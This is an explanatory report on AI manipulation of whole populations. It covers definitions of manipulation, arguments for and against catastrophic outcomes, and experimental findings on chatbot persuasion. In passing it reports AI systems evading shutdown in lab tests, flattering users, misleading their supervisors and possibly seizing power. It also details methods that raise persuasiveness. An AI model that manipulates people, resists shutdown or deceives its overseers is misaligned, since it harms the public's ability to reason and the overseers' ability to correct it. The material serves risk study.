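# AI manipulation of whole populations: the catastrophic scenario, the evidence and the proposed international responses

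## What manipulating a whole population with AI would involve

Manipulating a whole population with AI means using AI systems to change what very large numbers of people believe or do by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. The most important systems here are large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text and can write and converse on almost any subject. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment from a scientific body that the General Assembly created in 2025. The same technology can also write posts for thousands of fake social media accounts. Some researchers and officials fear that a state, a private group, a company or an AI system could manipulate a whole country in these ways,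 and that the country might never recover.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger that is hard or impossible to reverse. Mass manipulation is described this way because it could damage the elections, courts and news organisations through which a society notices and corrects its mistakes. Fraud against ten thousand pensioners does terrible damage, but the police, courts and banks can still deal with it afterwards.

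### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug and explains why she recommends it is persuading him. A friend who sulks until you lend him your car is manipulating you. A seller who knows that a car has been in a crash but says it never has is deceiving the buyer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has open goals and offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, and deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats coercion separately because it takes options away.

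The sulking friend is a harder case than the car seller, and philosophers have never agreed on what makes his behaviour manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the rival accounts. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. This would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, but hardly any ordinary tactic bypasses reason completely. An influential variant defines manipulation as hidden influence, but people notice when they are being nagged or guilt-tripped. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which leaves out nagging, or as pressure, which leaves out misdirection. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation, and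 the encyclopedia reports his own view that the concept has no sharp boundary.

Much of the argument over what counts as manipulation concerns true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when the surgeon gives a 90 per cent survival rate than when she gives a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both figures are correct and she has to give one of them first, so it is unclear whether she manipulates the patient by deliberately choosing the encouraging one. The same question arises in every conversation with a chatbot that chooses which accurate facts to present and in what order.

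In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues call the main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed her mind may have responded to honest arguments, manipulative ones, or both. A change of opinion is therefore evidence of persuasion, but calling it manipulation requires a further judgment about how the change came about. Persuasion is also a legitimate part of politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models shift political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements do, and it attributes the danger to particular conditions such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and the mass spread of misinformation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classifies manipulation as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined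 to do.

### What differs from older propaganda

Rulers and parties have used every new medium to manipulate populations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) traces the history from the printing press, which spread ideas that challenged the state, through broadcasting, which returned influence to a few people, to social media, which let everyone address everyone. A radio propagandist sends the whole country one message, which opponents can hear and answer. Targeted advertising shows different messages to different parts of the audience, but people still have to devise the campaign, and an advert cannot reply to a reader who disagrees.

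AI lowers the cost of manipulating a population because an operator no longer has to pay people to write each post and reply. A chatbot can also respond to the specific objection a reader has just raised. Schroeder and colleagues expect that automated accounts could adapt far faster than a human team, by testing very large numbers of small variations in wording and keeping the ones that draw a response.

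Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran state-backed fake accounts, to illustrate the limits of influence campaigns that rely on human labour. During its 2016 operation on Twitter, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign that human labour is expensive and slow to adjust. Their reading is reasonable but incomplete, because such narrow exposure is mainly a failure of distribution, and cheaper writing does not by itself bring posts to new readers. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could easily miss.

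### Who could do it, and what they would need

Of the actors that might attempt this, states start with the most money, staff and patience, and at home they also have legal power over platforms and the press. Abroad, a state needs accounts that pass for local ones and must hide its involvement, because audiences will discount messages they recognise as coming from a foreign government. Language models produce fluent text but do not necessarily capture local grievances. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, therefore judges the most likely near-term threat to be a hybrid in which AI provides the volume and people provide cultural knowledge and credibility. A state may also target its own citizens. Schroeder and colleagues describe domestic political elites as major drivers of disinformation.

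A private group (a party, a consultancy, an extremist movement, a rich individual) can easily get a model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The United Nations panel points out that further training can strip the safeguards from such a model and that its producer cannot see what users do with it. But the group lacks an audience, so it has to build one, buy one or infiltrate somebody else's, while platforms look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

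A company that controls a widely used assistant already has both the model and the audience. Only a handful of organisations have trained the most capable models, so a decision inside one of them can affect a great many people. The company would need to keep any deliberate slant secret, because engineers, outside testers and users who compare answers could all expose it, and the company could then lose its business. A government might also force a company to manipulate people on its behalf, and the UN panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

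The fourth possibility is that an AI system manipulates people without instruction because its training gives it an incentive to do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) asks whether changing people would help a system do better on whatever its training rewards. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts a user sees, may do better if its users become more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. It can acquire that incentive without any engineer intending it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts a sense of intent that does not require a human-like mind. A system has intent in this sense if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.

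Chatbots already provide a mild example of manipulation when they flatter users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. The UN panel attributes this habit to people's preference for answers that agree with them. But flattery pushes each user further towards what they already thought, so it would be as likely to drive a population's views apart as to move them in one direction. To move a whole population in one direction, a system would need a goal that persists across conversations, contact with many people and some way to escape correction by its developers. The panel reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. These findings make the scenario worth studying, but they do not establish that any system has such a goal.

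### Three routes to the public

The most direct route is one-to-one conversation with a chatbot, which can answer each doubt a person raises for as long as the person stays. Nobody else sees the exchange, so no opponent can step in to correct it. The UN panel reports that post-training, meaning further training of a finished model to change how it behaves, can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, and that the operator's instructions can increase its persuasiveness further. The difficulty is starting the conversation, because someone has to open the app or answer the message, and most people have little wish to discuss politics with a stranger.

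Networks of fake accounts influence people by making a view look widely shared. Suppose that forty members of a town's online group, who have chatted there for a year about football and roadworks, begin to say they doubt that the council counted the votes honestly. A reader who would ignore one stranger may take forty as a sign of what the neighbours think. If one operator is using AI to run all forty accounts, they form an AI swarm, a group of personas that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to responses. Their apparent agreement is called synthetic consensus, the false appearance of broad public agreement. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. They also note that a crowd's judgment is useful only when its members judge independently, which the forty personas do not.

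A slant in widely used AI assistants could influence a population without a visible campaign. If an assistant consistently puts certain facts first and leaves out certain objections when users ask what a new law means or whether a vaccine is safe, the slant reaches everyone who asks, though each answer may be accurate taken alone. The company can introduce such a slant through post-training or standing instructions to the model. Outsiders can attempt it by planting text where developers collect training data. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit, and infer that it is aimed mainly at the programs that gather text for language models. This is good evidence of an attempt, but not of how far the network has altered any assistant's answers. A slant can also arise unintentionally, because models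 learn more from dominant languages and reflect the perspectives that come with them.

### The chain from capability to catastrophe

Seven conditions have to hold for a persuasive AI model to ruin a society. Each builds on the one before and requires a different kind of evidence.

| Link | What has to hold | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable model | The model can change minds, or pass for a person, well enough to be worth using | Benchmarks; experiments that compare models with people and with advertisements |
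| Access | The manipulator can use the model for this purpose | Release terms, prices, tests of safeguards |
| Reach | Enough people see the content or talk to the model | Usage figures, platform data on exposure, campaign costs |
| Changed beliefs | People think differently, and go on doing so when they hear the other side | Randomised experiments with later follow-up |
| Changed behaviour | People vote, spend, protest or stay at home differently | Experiments with real stakes, field trials, turnout records |
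| Damage to institutions | Elections, courts or the press stop working or lose public acceptance | Long-running surveys of trust, case studies of political crises |
| Failure to recover | Later elections, courts, journalists and opponents do not repair the damage | History and theory |

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate reach from belief, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it. From two survey experiments and a real-world simulation exercise, they concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily, but that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots. Use has since grown. Experiments with recruited participants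 cannot show how many people would have listened unprompted, so measuring reach requires data from platforms and campaigns. Reaching people is also much harder for some of the four manipulators than for others. A private group may fail to find an audience, whereas a company with a popular assistant already has one.

Changing people's beliefs may not change their behaviour, so Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for commitments, including commitments of money, as well as opinions. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, had first either talked to a model or read information cards. The frequency of manipulative tactics in a model's messages did not consistently predict how far it moved people, so counting tactics in transcripts is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on the reader. Ethics limits what such studies can show, because researchers may not seriously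 harm participants to find out whether a model could.

Manipulation can damage institutions without making anyone believe a particular lie, because it can change people's beliefs about what they can trust. One form of this damage is epistemic erosion, the gradual loss of a society's collective ability to tell true from false. Another is the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for the benefit a wrongdoer gains because the existence of convincing fakes makes real evidence easier to deny. For example, a minister caught taking a bribe in a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, and may escape consequences if enough people are unsure. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of a swarm makes people suspicious of one another. This loss of trust is difficult to attribute to AI, since trust in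 institutions was falling in many countries before language models arrived. A survey that records a further fall cannot show how much of it AI caused.

Manipulating a population would be a catastrophe, rather than a grave wrong, if the country could not recover from it. A country with a working opposition and another vote in four years can correct an election decided by manipulation. It can no longer do so if the people whom the manipulation brought to power can postpone the next vote or throw out its result. Schroeder and colleagues describe "emergency" measures of this kind as the extreme end of their scenario. Their claim is conditional, and they also name trends that could work against this outcome, such as a return to news outlets that verify what they publish. No experiment can settle which trends would prevail.

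## Why some researchers think it could be catastrophic

Researchers who fear that a manipulated country would not recover cannot test this by experiment, so they have to argue from premises about how societies work. They disagree about what would do the damage. Some describe a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Others describe a society too divided to deal with an emergency, one worn down by many smaller harms, or one that hands its culture and politics to machines without anybody intending it.

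### Harmful or catastrophic

An election won by deception harms democracy, but it is a catastrophe only if the country cannot recover. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a stricter standard in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), adopting Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction would qualify, as would a permanent and dystopian dictatorship. One country trapped under a cruel government would suffer a catastrophe, but humanity as a whole could still have a good future.

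Much of the public alarm about disinformation concerns harm short of catastrophe. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the greatest global risk in 2024 and 2025 and the second greatest for 2026, according to *Can Democracy Survive the Age of AI?*. The Forum says it fears disrupted democracies and weaker social cohesion, and countries have recovered from both. People who doubt the catastrophic scenario can also expect real harm. Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the nightmare in which AI swings elections "isn't even close", but does worry that governments, politicians and news organisations will lose the public's trust by using AI carelessly.

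### Failing to respond to an emergency

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, warns that personalised influence campaigns may destabilise people's "shared sense of reality". It adds that persuasive AI could obstruct collective action against dangers to society, including dangers from AI itself. Bales describes how this might come about. Disinformation gives people false beliefs and makes them distrust reliable sources, while AI changes society so fast that even careful people struggle to stay informed. People settle into separate groups with separate facts, and the groups cannot agree on what the problems are. He mentions in a footnote that a society weakened in this way could be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. Put in steps, the argument runs:

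1. Some emergencies are survivable only if enough people agree on roughly what is happening and whom to believe.
2. AI manipulation could destroy that agreement.
3. An emergency of this kind may arrive while the agreement is missing, and its damage would be irreversible.
4. So AI manipulation could turn a survivable emergency into a catastrophe.

Suppose a lethal new virus spreads and a health ministry asks people to stay home for a month. If a third of the country believes the ministry invented the outbreak, the virus keeps spreading among them and then reaches everyone else.

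The claim that manipulation could destroy the agreement is the most doubtful step. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), the fullest statement of the sceptical case, points out that people quickly accepted that Russia had attacked Ukraine and that Queen Elizabeth II had died. They could do so because they trust journalists on these matters and the journalists agreed. Most people also rely on a few sources for their news, so a flood of posts from strangers should change little. However, Simon and Altay concede that flooding is a concern when people are very uncertain whom to trust, and that AI content could have more impact where little other information is circulating. The first weeks of a new disease are like this, because scientists are still finding out how it spreads and officials revise their advice. The claim is therefore weak for ordinary times but much stronger for the emergencies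 that the argument is about.

In a war scare, the mistaken beliefs of one or two people can matter more than public opinion. The Center for AI Safety recounts an incident near Cuba in 1962, when American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine. The captain thought war had broken out and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow commander, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. The mistake nearly led to a nuclear attack, and public opinion played no part. In a similar crisis, a manipulated public would matter mainly through the pressure it put on leaders to strike or to refuse a compromise. A population united in the false belief that its neighbour has attacked could be more dangerous than a divided one.

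In this argument, the scale of the disaster comes from a virus or a war, and manipulation makes the response fail. Covid-19 killed millions of people and set neighbours against each other over masks and vaccines, yet societies recovered. The argument therefore requires an emergency that leaves far less room for error, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear crisis, and a response that would have worked without the manipulation.

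### A government that nobody can remove

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best-known researcher to connect AI persuasion with the loss of democracy. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, asks readers to imagine armies of AI "trolls" on social media, each of which studies what a person has posted and then talks to that person to change their political opinions. He also expects governments to use AI to tighten their hold on power, through surveillance of streets and online discussion and through automated policing and weapons. The Center for AI Safety adds that powerful actors could exploit chatbots that people have come to regard as friends, and that authoritarian governments could present a censorship system as a "fact-checking" AI. Their shared argument has roughly this form:

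1. A few people or organisations will control the most persuasive AI systems.
2. They can use those systems to win power.
3. Once in power, they can use AI to block the ways in which people normally remove a government.
4. A government that nobody can remove will do great and lasting harm.
5. So control of the most persuasive systems could lead to a catastrophe.

Bengio supports the claim about lasting harm by arguing that dictators make bad decisions with unwarranted confidence, because nobody around them can check their judgment. He adds that they care more about keeping power than about dangers to their population. He compares them to a machine-learning system that settles on one interpretation of its data, whereas people in a democracy debate several. He concludes that authoritarian governments are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI, so they could cause disaster through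 a single mistake as well as through long oppression. The Center for AI Safety worries that AI could stop moral progress. If the rulers of a slave-owning society had been able to stop public opinion from changing, for example, slavery might never have ended.

The argument depends most on the premise about blocking removal, which is also the hardest to defend. Dictators fall when generals turn on them, when soldiers refuse to shoot, when the money runs out, or when they die without an agreed successor. Better propaganda does little to stop an ambitious general. Valentin Weber thinks China's party-state cannot tame human unpredictability, according to the summary of his essay on the country's AI surveillance in Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates*.

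*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a better defence of the premise. It notes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. If machines did the watching and the policing, a government would no longer depend on their consent. In this version, however, automated force makes the government permanent. Persuasion may help it win office and may keep its opponents from organising, but persuasion alone has never been shown to keep a government in power for good.

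It is also uncertain whether a few organisations will control the most persuasive systems, because several companies compete to build them and anyone can download an open-weight model. According to Bengio, licensing developers and limiting open release could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but could also leave a handful of laboratories with excessive power.

A government that could not be removed would be a catastrophe for its own people. It would put humanity at risk only if its rule spread or its decisions endangered everyone. In a scenario Bengio describes, a single democracy controls the most advanced AI and then stops being democratic in a political crisis, which could endanger people everywhere.

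### Lesser harms that compound

Bales does not rely on a dictator or on any single disaster. His "polycrisis" model consists of three claims, which he names in capitals:

- HARMS: AI will cause harm in several distinct ways, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.
- INTERACTION: these harms will make one another much worse.
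- CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

INTERACTION is the claim that harms such as disinformation and unemployment will together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales believes this mainly because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and coup attempts. Repeated attacks and accidents can exhaust institutions, just as Covid-19 at its peak left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to repair what everyone else relies on. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what to do. The harms can also reinforce each other. For example, disinformation can disrupt society enough that jobs disappear, and the people who lose them can become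 more receptive to disinformation.

Bales then describes three ways such a crisis could end in existential catastrophe. A small elite could gain lasting control. People could hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody directs society any more. Or AI systems could seize power, which Bales thinks more plausible in a society already in crisis than in a healthy one. In this last case, Bales also worries, as does the Center for AI Safety, that an AI system might mislead or influence the people who supervise it.

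CATASTROPHE is openly speculative, but INTERACTION is the better claim to challenge, because harms can also restrain each other. Bales himself notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms from AI. He sets such cases aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. He compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who study possible mission failures without claiming that failure is inevitable. This is a sensible way to find dangers worth investigating, but it doesn't show how likely they are, since anyone who leaves out the restraining effects will find that harms grow.

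Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same objection to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation by AI assistants combines with insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights until society collapses. He argues that all the feedback in her scenario reinforces the risks, whereas in reality people would notice what was happening to them, quarrel about what it meant and organise against it.

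Disinformation is only one of several harms in Bales's polycrisis model, and the rest of the argument would still stand if it turned out to be harmless. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. But modest effects matter in his model, because manipulation too weak to decide an election might still make a strained society slower to act. For that to end in catastrophe, the other harms have to be severe and happen at about the same time, and something has to turn the strain into collapse or permanent control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual risks as lesser disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event triggers the disaster.

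### Losing control without a manipulator

Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could lose control of its future even if nobody tries to take it. By "disempowerment" they mean that people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. Their argument begins with an unusual explanation of why societies serve their members at all:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
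2. AI will replace people in most of these roles, because organisations that keep people will lose to organisations that do not.
3. The systems will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to correct them.
4. Loss of influence in one system will make it harder to defend influence in the others.
5. So people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

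States that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens than other states do, so they have less need to listen to them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave in the same way.

The part of the argument closest to manipulation is about culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competitors that survive by spreading. A recipe spreads because it feeds people well. A harmful ideology can spread too, but it needs living followers, so it tends to die out if it ruins them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful ideology could persist with few human supporters. People slowly learned to be wary of spam email, but AI could test messages so fast that it would find people's weaknesses before they had time to become wary.

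Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The researchers acknowledge that the harm was small, but nobody had planned for the personality to spread.

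Ordinary incentives are enough to disempower people, even if nobody plots to do so. AI companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, states race one another, and people who love a chatbot want others to accept the relationship. The result might look pleasant at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich and well entertained but have little say. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities or keep basic freedoms, and AI-driven content may reliably override their judgment.

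It is hard to believe that people would let all this happen, and Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw this objection and reply that resistance can backfire. If citizens ask the government to protect them from harmful AI content, the government gains power over what they see and hear. This danger is real, but many democracies have regulated broadcasting for decades and remained democracies, so the reply shows only that resistance might fail.

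Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, just as a false rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a solvent bank. Resistance could therefore prevent a gradual loss of control but bring on a sudden crisis instead.

In this argument, catastrophe requires that AI irreversibly replace people in nearly all the work that gives them influence. Manipulation is not required for that to happen, and would not be enough on its own. A country whose culture was full of AI-written posts would not meet the condition if its citizens still staffed the army and paid the taxes.

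### What the sceptics say

Simon and Altay are among the researchers who have argued since 2023 that fears of AI misinformation are exaggerated. They write mostly about elections and news in democracies, so their argument applies much more to the idea of winning power through persuasion than to gradual disempowerment, which does not assume that anyone sets out to persuade.

Simon and Altay argue that people are hard to persuade about things that matter to them. American parties and interest groups spent more than 15 billion dollars on the 2024 election cycle, but an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments, which Simon and Altay cite, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal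 effect. Party loyalty, social identity and personal experience shape people's votes long before a campaign begins.

Chatbots may be more effective than advertisements. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports experiments that in many cases moved opposition voters by ten percentage points or more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that a smaller effect was still detectable five to ten months later. Altay himself told New Scientist, as reproduced by Brewminate, that such effects are "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns and closer to the effect of an expert talking to someone in person. Simon answers that participants in such experiments are often paid to talk to the chatbot. At home, people can ignore a chatbot they distrust, just as they ignore politicians they dislike.

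Being hard to persuade also protects people less against doubt than against adopting new beliefs. A review covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which Simon and Altay cite as evidence against gullibility, found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. That scepticism makes them harder to persuade, even when a health ministry has to convince them of an unwelcome fact within a week.

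Competition is a second defence. In the experiments Waldron reports, chatbots moved voters in either direction, so if one party uses persuasive chatbots, its rivals can too, and the effects may largely cancel out. This works best when the rivals have similar models and can reach similar audiences. It fails where the government controls the main assistants and bans the others, which is the situation Bengio fears. Even if the effects on votes cancel out, trust can fall on both sides when each uses AI to persuade voters that the other's evidence is fake.

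Sceptics also appeal to history. Scholars once thought that mass media could inject opinions into a passive audience, but abandoned the idea when they found mostly small and indirect effects. After 2016, many people believed that the data company Cambridge Analytica had swung votes with personalised advertisements, but later research largely discredited the claims. Simon and Altay call this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a phrase from the psychologist Amy Orben, and judge that the large effects predicted for AI in the 2024 elections did not appear. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", though it also finds that models are becoming more persuasive.

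Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, explain why fears about misinformation keep failing to come true. Misinformation is already plentiful and cheap to produce, but most people consume very little of it and those who consume a lot seek it out, so more supply does not create more demand. They calculate that, because people read much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable news before misinformation outweighed reliable news.

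This is a strong argument against the claim that a flood of fake articles will overwhelm the public. It is weaker against a chatbot that people choose to consult, because they already want its answers, which can be slanted. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then misinform them. By 2025 Simon and Altay listed such relationships among the main arguments they had to address. All three also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Some past fears of propaganda were justified, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideologies have driven people to genocide.

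Finally, the same persuasive ability can do good. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and eased worries about a vaccine. In one, the model weakened belief in false conspiracies but not in real ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme, which suggests that the truth may have an advantage when a model argues from evidence. If so, widespread use of chatbots could repair some of the shared understanding that an emergency response depends on. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also promote false beliefs. Whether an assistant corrects errors or spreads them depends partly on the instructions of the company or government that runs it, and a ruler who wanted to stay in office would have little reason to tell it to correct them.

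## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Most of the evidence that chatbots can change people's minds comes from experiments that randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot. The main ones published since 2025 had more than 100,000 participants in total. A conversation of about ten minutes usually moved people's opinions several points towards the chatbot's side. Chatbots tended to be most persuasive when they made many factual claims, some of them false.

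### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a tax on sugary drinks. They recruit several thousand people through a website that pays its members to take part in research, and ask each person to rate the tax from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. People in the treatment group discuss the tax with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. People in the control group chat about something unrelated or have no conversation. Then everyone rates the tax again.

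If the treatment group ends on an average of 59 and the control group on 50, the effect is nine percentage points. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and willingness to change their minds, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation. They need the control group because people's answers also change for other reasons, such as having already thought about the question. Some researchers contact everyone again weeks or months later to see how much of the difference remains.

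An average shift of nine points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people changed sides. Researchers also use different units. Some report the share of people who support a policy, which can jump if many people move from just below the dividing line to just above it, even though their ratings on a long scale would barely change. A percentage gain in persuasiveness also differs from a gain in percentage points. A new instruction that raises a chatbot's effect from eight points to ten adds two percentage points but makes the chatbot 25 per cent more persuasive.

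### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines why some chatbots persuade better than others. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 707 political issues and 19 language models. On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the side they argued for. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which moved readers by 6.1 points.

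The researchers report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and prompting by as much as 27 per cent. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. When the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points. When it was to supply facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points. The second effect is 27 per cent larger than the first, but the difference is only 2.3 points. The other changes that the researchers tried also look modest in points:

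| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same kind of program, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
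| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model.

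A group that cannot get a company's best model to help could instead train a free one to be more persuasive. It would need tens of thousands of conversations in which someone had measured how much people's opinions changed, and these are expensive to collect. The British AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, does not share most of the transcripts from its later experiments, partly because they could help someone train a persuasive model. This training improved commercial models much less, so it mainly helped weak models catch up with strong ones.

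Larger models were more persuasive when researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, size had no reliable effect, because each company trains its models differently. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. If the overall trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would gain only about 3.2 points. This is evidence against the fear that building bigger chatbots will be enough to make them irresistible. They could still become so through changes in post-training, which a company can make in a few months. The update to GPT-4o had a larger effect than that hundredfold increase in computing power would.

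Personalisation had little effect, which is the most surprising result given how much people feared it after Cambridge Analytica. The researchers gave some models the person's opinion and reasons, and in some cases age, gender, education, party and other details. No method of using this information added more than one point. But the experiments tested only a limited kind of personalisation, because an assistant that someone has confided in for two years might know much more about them than a few survey answers reveal.

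A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### More claims and more false ones

Across the different instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models did worse when told to use some techniques that political campaigners admire than when simply told to be persuasive. These techniques included deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's own values.

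Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. A sample of its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62 per cent of them accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, 78 per cent of them accurate. The program that picked persuasive replies also made open-source models slightly less accurate.

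This trade-off does not mean that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. A campaign could therefore mislead many people without telling its chatbot to lie.

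People in these conversations struggle to notice false claims. In the later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The instruction to supply facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used the same instruction in a 2025 experiment and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1 became much less persuasive with it, and its effect on the share of people who took its side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that newer models already use plenty of evidence when simply asked to persuade, so asking for more makes them tedious. A figure such as 27 per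 cent applies to a particular set of models in a particular year.

### Where the 25-point figure comes from

In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of the study with 76,977 participants, says a model "shifted opposition voters by a striking 25 percentage points". This figure appears to correspond to an estimate of 26.1 points in the manuscript that *Science* accepted. The estimate was 26.5 points in an earlier draft.

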